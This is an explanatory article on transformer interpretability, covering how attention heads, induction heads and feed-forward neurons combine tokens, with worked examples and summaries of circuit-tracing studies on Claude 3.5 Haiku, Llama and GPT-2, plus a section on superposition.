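Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay". When the current word is "in" or "at", the head attends to "keep", and full weight on "keep" adds 3 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Changing the current word can change the weight, but this scales both additions equally, so a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to each. The head therefore also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

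Elhage and colleagues call this a bug, though probably a worthwhile trade for the model, and they found it often. In mathematical terms, the head can represent a function of three tokens only as a product of two functions of two tokens:

f(A, B, C) = f₁(A, B) × f₂(A, C)

No factor depends on both B and C, but other parts of the model can reduce the error. The direct term can lower "bay" after "in", regardless of what came earlier. A second head can separate the two phrases completely if one head attends from "in" and raises "mind" while the other attends from "at" and raises "bay".

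That remedy needs a head for each phrase. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that a model can run out of heads if many skip-trigrams share a source token, and may then spread the skip-trigrams over combinations of heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs of such spreading in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, built from simple units that could each mix several heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every unit to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active units to be equally accurate. They describe these results as preliminary, but looking at heads one at a time may be the wrong way to describe what a model has learned to copy.

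#### What skip-trigrams leave out

A list of skip-trigrams also omits the competition for weight. Adhikari cites an argument from 2023 that a one-layer model can therefore express more than any set of skip-trigrams. An invented language with four sentences shows why:

- really good so smile
- really bad so frown
- not good so frown
- not bad so smile

The model has to predict the last word. "Really", "not", "good" and "bad" each appear once before "smile" and once before "frown", so none of them alone helps predict which word comes last.

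Suppose each word added a fixed amount to the lead of "smile" over "frown": r for "really", n for "not", g for "good", b for "bad" and c for "so". To get every sentence right, the model would need

r + g + c > 0 and n + b + c > 0

r + b + c < 0 and n + g + c < 0

Adding the two inequalities in the top line gives r + n + g + b + 2c > 0, and adding the two in the bottom line gives r + n + g + b + 2c < 0. These can't both be true, so no set of fixed amounts works.

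Two attention heads in one layer can combine "not" or "really" with "good" or "bad" to predict "smile" or "frown". The first head has a very high attention score for "not", a moderate score for "good" and "bad", and a low score for everything else. It copies nothing from "not", but makes "smile" more likely when it attends to "good" and "frown" more likely when it attends to "bad". This gives the right prediction in sentences with "really". In sentences with "not", nearly all of the head's attention goes to "not", so it adds almost nothing. The second head has a very high score for "really" instead, so it adds almost nothing in sentences with that word. In sentences with "not", it makes "frown" more likely when it attends to "good" and "smile" more likely when it attends to "bad".

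In "not good so", the head that attends to "good" supplies all of the lead for "frown". "Not" affects the prediction only by reducing the attention weight on "good" in the other head, so a table of contributions by source position would show zero for "not", even though replacing it with "really" would reverse the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues mention that the attention weight on one token also depends on the other tokens the head can attend to. Skip-trigrams are therefore not an exact description of a trained one-layer model, though they may still be a good approximation for many of its heads.

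### A second layer

In a one-layer model, the vector a head copies from a position contains only that token's embedding and perhaps its position. Heads in a second layer can copy more, because the first layer's heads have added information from other tokens to the vector at every position. The vector at "river" may also contain information about "Russian", so a second-layer head can bring information about both words to the last position by attending to "river" alone.

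The added information can change what a second-layer head copies by changing its values. It can also change where the head attends by changing its keys or query.

A change in the values only lengthens the path from word to prediction. If a first-layer head and a second-layer head each attend to the previous token, information from two tokens back reaches the last position, weighted by the product of the two attention weights. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. In a two-layer model they studied, they removed the contributions of every virtual head while holding all attention weights at their recorded values. This had little effect on the model's accuracy. The second layer mattered mainly because the first layer had changed its keys.

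The arrangement varies by task. Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on the name task, and it did about as well as the two-head model. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's query reduced accuracy by about 100%. Removing it from the values reduced accuracy by about 93%, and removing it from the keys reduced accuracy by about 27%.

#### Induction heads

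In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, the first layer's effect on the second layer's keys produced induction heads, which copy whatever came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. For example, if a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once, an induction head copies "urs" when the text reaches "D" again.

1. At the first "urs", a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies "D". The vector at "urs" now contains the information that "D" came before it.
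2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the new "D" has a large dot product with the key of any position that "D" came before. Most of the weight therefore goes to "urs".
3. The head copies "urs" and raises its logit.

If "D" has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token and adds little.

A one-layer model can copy "urs" after "D" only if it learned in training that one can plausibly follow the other. An induction head can copy a token without having learned which tokens it plausibly follows. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random sequences of tokens, repeating each sequence three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions. After correcting an error in their measure of how strongly heads in the two layers interact, they found that two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so these heads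 could match more than one token of context.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match contexts of any fixed length. In the proof, a first-layer head weights the preceding tokens in proportion to powers of three. Every arrangement of tokens gives a different weighted sum, so the sum shows which token was in each position.

Several circuits can often solve the same task. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied attention-only models on tasks such as finding what followed one token and then looking up what followed that. When more than one circuit could work, the model's random initialization determined which one it learned, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. Jermyn and colleagues found that units in their 18-layer model vary smoothly from those that copy a single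 association, like skip-trigrams, to those that copy a wide range of information, like induction heads, with no clear division between the two.

### How partial matches share the weight

The last few tokens of a context have often never appeared together earlier in the text, though some of them have. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what an induction head can do in this case. They used artificial text generated by Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last k tokens. Each sequence follows different rules, so the model has to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself.

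Their proof concerns a simplified two-layer transformer with no feed-forward layers, which stores the outputs of its layers side by side instead of adding them together. In the first layer, k heads copy the k preceding tokens to each position. In the second, one head compares the last k tokens of the context with the k tokens before each earlier position, place by place. Every match adds an amount β to that position's attention score. If m places match, the attention weight is proportional to

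exp(β × m)

Each extra matching token therefore multiplies the weight by exp(β), much as adding logits multiplies probabilities. The matching tokens don't have to be next to each other.

For example, with k = 2, a context might end in "Russian river". "Russian river" might have appeared once before, followed by "Volga", while "river" appeared ten times after some other word, each time followed by "Thames". With β = 2, the full match gets a relative weight of exp(4), or about 55, and each partial match gets exp(2), or about 7.4, so the ten partial matches together outweigh the full match. In this simplified model the attention weights are the predicted probabilities, so "Thames" would get 58% and "Volga" 42% if no other passages had any weight. With β = 3, the full match gets a weight of about 403 and the ten partial matches about 201 together, so "Volga" would lead with 67%.

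As β increases, longer matches get more of the weight, until the head in effect counts only exact matches. If there are no exact matches, the weight automatically shifts to shorter ones. Before neural networks, builders of language models had to design such rules by hand, because counts based on only a few exact matches are unreliable.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on chains with k = 2 and five possible tokens. Heads that used only exact matches made large errors on short sequences. When the researchers set β according to the sequence's length, the predictions came close to the best possible. Trained models also learned to spread their weight over partial matches.

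The models also used a special token at the start of the sequence to handle rare contexts. This token has a fixed weight before normalisation, which it spreads equally over all possible next tokens. After normalisation, its share of the weight is larger when there are fewer good matches, which makes the prediction less certain.

In a further test, contexts that shared their most recent token followed similar rules. Models trained on this data gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the older one. A standard two-layer transformer, with feed-forward layers and normalisation, learned the same two-stage process. Natural text is much more varied than these chains, so the exponential formula may not describe induction heads in large models exactly.

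### Linear copying, non-linear choice

Elhage and colleagues suggest running an attention-only model twice on the same text, recording the attention weights in the first run and reusing them unchanged in the second. In the second run, each logit is a linear function of the tokens (again ignoring normalisation), so the tokens' separate contributions add up. Outside this experiment, changing one token can change the attention weights on all the others, and in a model with several layers it can also change later keys and queries. Attention therefore copies information linearly but computes its weights nonlinearly, so even a model without feed-forward layers does more than add up a separate contribution from each token.

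Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied what determines which tokens Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to. Their group's earlier method kept the attention weights fixed. For a prompt that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended in "Aunt", that method showed that the model predicted "Sally" because it had copied from the earlier "Sally", but not why it had attended to that word rather than another.

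To find out, the researchers described the vector at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. The query and the key are then also sums, so the attention score has one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. The heads that copied "Sally" gave high scores to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", which changed how much weight the heads gave "Sally" but not what they would copy from it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

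Several partial matches can also add up in a single attention score. When the text mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended in "Aunt Mary", the model predicted "Sue". "Mary" in the query matched a key feature for "the token after Mary", and an aunt-or-uncle feature in the query matched the aunt-or-uncle feature in the key. If each match added 2 to the score, either alone would multiply the weight of "Sue" relative to other positions by about 7.4, and both together would multiply it by about 55.

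The choice can also depend on information that the model has computed from the words. Kamath and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B between two wrong dates. The heads that brought "B" to the last position had high scores for a feature that marked correct answers, which the model had computed from the question and the date. When the researchers weakened this feature in the keys for option B and strengthened it in those for A or C, the model's answer changed. Their method splits each position's score into parts but doesn't directly explain how positions compete, so they had to work out by hand why other positions received less weight.

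## How feed-forward layers respond to combinations of tokens

Attention heads copy information about several tokens to one position, and the feed-forward layer at that position processes the result. The layer's non-linear function lets a pair of tokens have an effect that neither has alone. If the model only added up what each token supplied, a token's effect on the next-token scores would not depend on which other tokens accompanied it.

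### A test for additivity

Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and let z be the logit of "basketball". To check whether the two names have separate effects, we can compare four prompts: one with both names, two with only one of them, and one with neither. If "Michael" always adds a and "Jordan" always adds b to some starting value c, then

z(neither) = c

z(Michael) = c + a

z(Jordan) = c + b

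z(Michael, Jordan) = c + a + b

and so

z(Michael, Jordan) − z(Michael) − z(Jordan) + z(neither) = 0

The table shows invented logits for a model that passes this test and one that fails it.

| Name in the prompt | Additive model | Model with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| John Smith | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Smith | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| John Jordan | 2 | 2 |
| Michael Jordan | 2.5 | 7 |
| Result of the test | 0 | 4.5 |

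If neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" raised the logit of "basketball" by itself, a and b would both be zero, and an additive model would score "basketball" no higher after "Michael Jordan" than after "John Smith". An additive model therefore can't raise a token's logit only when both words are present. In the earlier example, "Volga" got the highest logit without an interaction because "Russian" and "river" each raised its logit.

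The test has to use logits rather than probabilities. The four tokens in that example would each have a probability of 25% if the context contained neither "Russian" nor "river". The test would then give 79 − 26 − 26 + 25 = 52 percentage points for Volga's probabilities, even though the logits are additive.

A nonzero result shows that two words interact somewhere in the model. The interaction could come from the attention weights, as with "not good so frown", from the final normalisation, or from the feed-forward layers. A single feed-forward neuron is enough to produce an interaction.

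### A neuron that needs both inputs

A neuron computes the dot product of the residual stream with its own learned vector, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear function. One of the simplest such functions replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a is 1 if the stream contains the information "the previous token was Michael" and 0 otherwise, and that b does the same for "the current token is Jordan". A neuron that weights both equally and has a constant of −1 computes

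activation = max(0, a + b − 1)

| "Michael" (a) | "Jordan" (b) | a + b − 1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The additivity test on the activation gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a second learned vector and adds the result to the residual stream. If a later attention head copies this result to the last position, where it raises the logit of "basketball" by 4.5, the neuron accounts for the whole interaction in the previous table.

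An attention head must first copy "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The previous-token heads that help to form induction heads can do this.

The neuron performs a logical AND only if a and b are always 0 or 1. If "Michael" supplied 2 instead of 1, the neuron would be active without "Jordan". If both names supplied 0.5, it would stay inactive. With other weights and constants, a neuron responds to other combinations. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, a + b + c − 2) is active only when all three inputs are 1, and max(0, a − b) is active only when a is 1 and b is 0.

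Real models use smoother functions. GPT-2 uses GELU, which lets through small negative values near zero. In Llama models, each neuron multiplies two numbers based on different dot products with the stream. If one number depends only on "Michael" and the other only on "Jordan", their product is zero unless both names are present. The product can also be strongly negative, which reverses the vector the neuron adds.

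### Feed-forward layers as memories

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, writes GPT-2's feed-forward layer as

output = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the normalised stream at one position, σ is GELU, and b_in and b_out are learned constants. Each neuron has one row of W_in and one column of W_out. A GPT-2 layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so GPT-2 Medium, whose stream has 1,024 entries, has 4,096 neurons per layer.

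Starting in 2021, interpretability researchers described a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. A neuron's row in W_in is its key, and its column in W_out is its value. When the residual stream matches a key, the layer adds the corresponding value in proportion to the neuron's activation. Attention also uses keys and values, but an attention head computes them from the current context, whereas a feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed after training. Feed-forward layers also don't apply a softmax across neurons, so one neuron can activate without reducing the activations of the others.

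By 2023, researchers had extended this account to names that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. For "Colosseum", it has three steps:

1. Attention heads in early layers copy information about the earlier fragments to the last fragment.
2. Neurons that respond to this combination of fragments add a vector for the whole name.
3. Further feed-forward layers add facts about the named thing, such as its city and country.

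The first two steps are called detokenization. The third is the enrichment that Chughtai and colleagues described for the Colosseum prompt.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes an example of detokenization in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The French word "contraire" ("opposite") is split into several tokens, which the model combined to activate features for the idea of an opposite. These features were also active in other languages. When the model read the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. This is consistent with the model assembling words in its early layers and converting ideas back into tokens in its late layers.

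Later work has revised the idea that each neuron stores one fact. Many neurons are active for several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues analysed features instead. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can be just as useful as features for some tasks. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are" after "The parents". When they left about 200 neurons unchanged and set all the others to their average activations, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. Earlier comparisons had usually used the components of each layer's output vector instead of its neurons' activations, and this required about 100 times as many units.

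A neuron's key can also depend on much more than the nearby words. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations on web text back to the input tokens. The preceding eight tokens accounted well for the activations only in the first three layers. Neurons in those layers could be combining adjacent fragments into words and names, while later neurons respond to information from further back in the text.

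### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas, "capital" and Austin.

To find out, they built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons of the feed-forward layers. They trained the features to approximate these layers' outputs, with only a few active at a time. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention weights and added correction terms for what the features failed to reproduce. They could then calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and draw the connections as a graph. Finally, they grouped features with similar roles by hand.

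The graph for the Dallas prompt contained these connections:

- "Dallas" activated features related to Texas, with some help from features for "state".
- "Capital" activated "say a capital" features, which raise the scores of capital cities in general.
- The Texas and "say a capital" features both activated "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin".
- The Dallas features also activated the "say Austin" features directly, bypassing Texas.

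The model therefore used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

To check the graph against the original model, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time. They set its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values, which reverses the group's contribution to the stream instead of removing it. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

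Next, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a similar graph, with features for California and "say Sacramento". When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger activation. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also compared the Dallas and Oakland prompts, and reports that features in early layers carried over in 64% of cases, while later "say" features were more specialised in raising particular outputs.

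The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. It doesn't show that the last step requires both inputs in the way the "Michael Jordan" neuron does. The Texas features could raise the score of "Houston" a lot and that of "Austin" a little less, while the "say a capital" features raise the scores of many capitals, including Austin. "Austin" would then have the highest score by addition alone, as "Volga" did. Inhibiting either group of features, or swapping Texas for California, would also give much the same results if the model only added their effects.

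### A case that addition can't solve

In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model computes 36 + 59, a case in which a sum of separate scores could not work. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 and for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. It includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature activates others for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95.

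Adding separate scores for each number's last digit can't give the last digit of the sum. Two numbers ending in 0 have a sum ending in 0, and so do two numbers ending in 5, but a number ending in 0 plus one ending in 5 has a sum ending in 5, in either order. The same pattern appeared in the "smile" and "frown" sentences, where no set of fixed amounts gave every correct answer. The model needs a non-linear step, which the 6-and-9 feature provides for one pair of digits. After that, addition is enough to combine the two routes. Features for "ends in 5" can raise the scores of 85, 95 and 105 equally, and features for "near 92" then raise 95 the most.

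The researchers also found the 6-and-9 feature active in text that contained no explicit addition. In a list of references, it was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year of volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Suppressing the feature had little direct effect on the logits but a large indirect effect, because it weakened later features for the sum.

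The same combination of tokens can favour different next tokens in different contexts, since its result isn't always the answer. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 directly raised the score of "9". Together with features for the type of expression, they also activated other features that led to the correct answer, 27.

### The rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense in the sentence. The researchers expected features for rhyme and features for meaning to "constructively interfere" just before the last word, with both raising the logit of "rabbit."

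They found that an important part of the choice happened much earlier, at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. Features active at "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it", and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features at the line break later contributed to the word "like", by activating features that precede comparisons, and then to "rabbit" itself.

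To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green", repeating the experiment at different positions. The intervention changed the probabilities of the last word only at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

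The features at the line break are only part of the explanation, so rhyme and meaning may still reinforce each other at the last word. But an analysis of the last word alone would miss that the model had already combined signals seven words earlier. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned the last word, or the researchers' features may not have captured the plan.

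Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and each captures only a small part of what the model does. The graphs describe the replacement model, so the interventions on the original model are stronger evidence.

As in the "Aunt Sally" example, part of the explanation was missing when the model had to give the opposite of "small", because the attention weights were fixed. Features for the idea of an opposite appeared to work partly by changing where attention heads attended, which was a crucial step towards predicting "large".

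### Switching off groups of neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues later found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without building a replacement for its feed-forward layers. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals, including "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". For this question, they traced the answer back to 257 neurons, chose 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

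The team multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Multiplying the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron by values from 0 to 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

These groups depended on human judgement, so the same researchers automated the process in *ADAG*. Their software grouped neurons that depended on similar input tokens and had similar effects on the output, and language models then described each group. The researchers set the activations of one group at a time to 0, which removes the group's contribution without reversing it.

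| Group set to 0 | Probabilities for the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% |

Removing most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers. The third group in the table normally lowers the score of "Austin", so removing it slightly raised that token's probability.

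The change from "Austin" to "Texas" is large in terms of logits. Before the intervention, "Texas" had a probability of at most 3.5%, and afterwards "Austin" had at most 6.6%. The logit of "Texas" therefore rose relative to that of "Austin" by at least

log(96.5 / 3.5) + log(93.4 / 6.6) ≈ 6

Removing the "capital" group left strong evidence for Texas, and "Texas" became the most probable answer. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group had a smaller effect, perhaps because other neurons also carried information about Texas or connected Dallas directly to Austin.

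These experiments confirm that the model needs both kinds of information, but they do not show whether it adds their effects or responds only when both are present. The additivity test also requires the logits with both groups switched off. If the two groups contributed separately, switching off both would change the difference between the "Austin" and "Texas" logits by the sum of the changes from switching off each group alone.

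### How much of the non-linearity matters

A feed-forward layer can perform much of its computation without combining its inputs non-linearly. If we removed σ from Balogh's formula, the two matrices would merge into one, and the layer's output would be a linear function of its input. The output for a sum of vectors would then be the sum of their separate outputs.

Balogh measured how much less accurate a model becomes when a linear function replaces the feed-forward part of one layer. For each layer, Balogh fitted the linear function that best reproduced the layer's outputs on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia. Balogh measured accuracy by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower values are better.

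Replacing a single layer of GPT-2 Medium, with the rest of the model unchanged, raised perplexity by less than 3% for 70% of the layers and by only 1.6% for layer 8. Replacing the last layer raised it by 12.3%, and replacing the first was catastrophic.

The increase in perplexity from replacing a layer varied widely between models. In Pythia-2.8b, the model in the Colosseum example, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%. In the smallest Pythia model, replacing any layer raised perplexity by at least 8.6%.

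Balogh then trained a simple classifier to choose between the original layer and its linear replacement at each position. In GPT-2, the classifier could use the linear version at 25% to 56% of positions while raising perplexity by less than 1%. It was only slightly better than chance at identifying which positions needed the original layer, but it still worked because the choice made almost no difference at most positions. A small number of positions depended heavily on the non-linear function.

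The current token didn't predict which positions these were. Properties such as its frequency and part of speech explained 0.2% to 1.3% of the variation in the three layers that Balogh tested. Balogh also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the non-linear function at layer 12. Of the 149 that appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still seemed to need it there. So the same word may need a non-linear response in one context but not in another, as "Jordan" does in the invented example.

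Balogh compared the influence of token and context by splitting each layer's input into the token's own embedding (including its position vector) and everything else. The embedding part had a length of about 3.1 in every layer, while the context part grew from about twice that length in layer 1 (6.3) to about three times in layer 23 (9.7). The two parts had a cosine of about −0.35, so the context partly cancelled the embedding. A classifier that received only the context part was almost as accurate as one that received the whole input. If Balogh used normalised inputs here, as in the linear fits, the context part also includes the effect of the rescaling, so the ratio of lengths is only a rough measure of relative influence.

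Balogh argues that the non-linear function harms some layers, but the evidence for this is weaker. After further training, a version of GPT-2 Medium with four linear layers had a perplexity 10.2% below the original model's. Further training of the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%. Only a version that chose between linear and non-linear processing did better, with a reduction of 17.3%.

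Combinations of tokens can be important even when the average increase in perplexity is small. Most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on a rare pair of words, and other layers may be able to make up for the loss of one. In the Dallas question, the relevant neurons could matter greatly for "Austin" and hardly affect perplexity on Wikipedia. Still, Balogh's results suggest that much of what a feed-forward layer adds at a typical position is close to a linear function of its input, so an additive description may work well there.

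### Learning to combine two facts

The Dallas question requires the model to recall that Dallas is in Texas and then use that fact to recall another. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied when small transformers learn to do this without writing out the intermediate step. They call the intermediate item, such as Texas, the bridge.

The researchers created two artificial worlds with 500 entities each. The training data contained 5,000 single facts about each world, such as "a's mother is b", and 10,000 two-step statements about the first world only, such as "a's mother's birthplace is c". The researchers then tested the models on two-step questions about the second world. The models had seen both facts needed for each answer, but had never seen an entity from that world used as the bridge between two facts.

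Three existing designs, including a standard transformer with eight layers, answered at most 1.2% of these questions. Zhang and Chen attribute the standard model's failure to where it stores facts. Each layer has its own weights. An early layer may store the fact that answers a single-step question, but the second step of a two-step question takes place in a later layer, which needs its own copy of the fact. Nothing in the training data made the model store that copy for entities in the second world.

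A looped transformer avoids this problem by running the same layers twice, so the second pass can use the same stored facts as the first. Zhang and Chen found that the ordinary looped model still failed, which they attribute to the bridge reaching the second pass only as part of a vector in the residual stream. In single facts, the model had always received an entity as its token embedding. They therefore designed three looped models, called Baton, that convert the result of the first pass back into a token embedding before the second.

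Each model was trained in two ways. One method trained it to predict only the answer at the end of a sentence, as earlier studies had done. The other trained it to predict every token, as language models do. The table gives the highest accuracy on questions about the second world, averaged over several training runs for the Baton models.

| Model | Trained on answers only | Trained on every token |
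|---|---|---|
| Three existing designs | at most 1.2% | at most 1.2% |
| Baton-H | 100% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 69% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 78% |

Baton-H failed under ordinary language-model training because predicting the next token conflicted with finding the bridge. At the position where it should have identified a's mother, it had to predict the next word in the sentence, such as "birthplace". Removing that one target from training raised its highest accuracy to between 81% and 98%, although accuracy later fell again.

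The other two models find the bridge with a separate set of vectors that no training target affects directly. Their accuracy still declined as training on every token continued. By the end of training, Baton-Q₀ scored between 14% and 86% in different runs, compared with 96% to 100% when trained on answers only. During the decline, the model still recalled both single facts correctly but failed to use the bridge to find the second one. Zhang and Chen changed the training targets to remove effects of the particular sentences in the training data. This raised the average peak accuracy from 78% to 93% but didn't stop the decline.

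These models had only a few million parameters, and their training data contained few two-step statements for each fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama were trained on far more varied text, which may have included many two-step statements about Texas. Their success with Dallas is therefore compatible with Zhang and Chen's results, but doesn't show that they can combine every pair of facts they have learned.

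## What happens when the vectors overlap

Because unembedding vectors overlap, a component that raises the score of "Volga" also changes the scores of many other tokens. Some of this overlap is useful because it reflects real similarities between tokens. The rest occurs because there are too few dimensions to keep the vectors of unrelated tokens from overlapping.

### Overlap between related tokens

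Suppose a model has one direction for rivers and a perpendicular one for Russian places. These invented unembedding vectors use only those two directions.

| Token | River | Russian | Logit when the stream is (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volga | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Moscow | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Thames | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If "river" in the context adds (3, 0) to the stream and "Russian" adds (0, 3), the total is (3, 3) and "Volga" gets a probability of 91%. Neither contribution is specific to the Volga, but the token gains from both because its vector shares the first direction with other rivers and the second with Russian places.

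Shared directions help most with rare tokens. The Lena, a river in Siberia, probably appears in training text much less often than the Volga. Suppose the vector for "Lena" is also (1, 1), and the model learns to add to the river direction in a new kind of context. "Lena" then scores higher in that context too, even if it never appeared there during training. But "Lena" and "Volga" would always have the same logit, so the model needs more dimensions to tell them apart.

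In trained models, similar words end up with similar unembedding vectors, as *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) notes. But a high cosine between two of these vectors doesn't prove that the tokens are related. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) cite earlier research in which the unembedding vectors of language models tended to crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens pointed in broadly similar directions. If every vector contains the same component, that component adds the same number to every logit and doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

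### Superposition

Interpretability researchers use "superposition" to mean the storage of more features than there are dimensions. In physics, the word means the adding of waves, but not every sum of vectors in the residual stream involves superposition in the researchers' narrower sense. For example, a model that stores three features at right angles in three dimensions can add all three without superposition, while a model that stores them in two dimensions has superposition even when only one is active.

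*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small neural networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Each network had to compress a list of numbers, one per feature, into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. One set of experiments used 20 features and 5 dimensions, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. Networks without a non-linear function always stored only the five features whose errors counted most. Networks that replaced negative outputs with zero did the same when every feature was always active. As features became active less often, these networks stored more of them, at first by giving two features exactly opposite directions.

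An example with five features in two dimensions shows why rarity matters. The features A to E point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so the cosine between two directions is 0.31 if they are neighbours and −0.81 if they are not. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31, and replaces negative results with zero.

| Active features | Step | A | B | C | D | E |
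|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dot product | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A | Final reading | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | Dot product | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and C | Final reading | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the threshold removes all the interference, and the reading is correct apart from its size. When A and C are active together, the network misses both and reports B, which isn't active. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 2% of the cases where any is. So the network rarely makes this kind of mistake, and in return it can store three extra features.

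Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. One difference is that a transformer has no threshold between the unembedding and the softmax, so interference reaches the logits in full. The softmax still limits the damage. For example, adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.001% raises that probability only to about 0.003%.

### How large accidental overlaps are

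Random directions give a baseline for the size of accidental overlaps. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions is zero on average and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 1/16, or about 0.06, in 256 dimensions. Among many vectors, some pairs overlap more than this by chance. With n vectors, the largest overlap that a given vector has with any other is roughly

√(2 log n / d)

The forum post *how much superposition is there* calculates this worst-case overlap and checks the results against simulations. The short formula slightly overestimates the overlap, giving 0.16 for 16,000 features in 768 dimensions, while the post's more exact method gives 0.14. The table below applies the short formula to several model sizes.

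| Vectors | Dimensions | Typical overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 256 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 50,257 (the smallest GPT-2's vocabulary) | 768 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 201,088 (gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary) | 2,880 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
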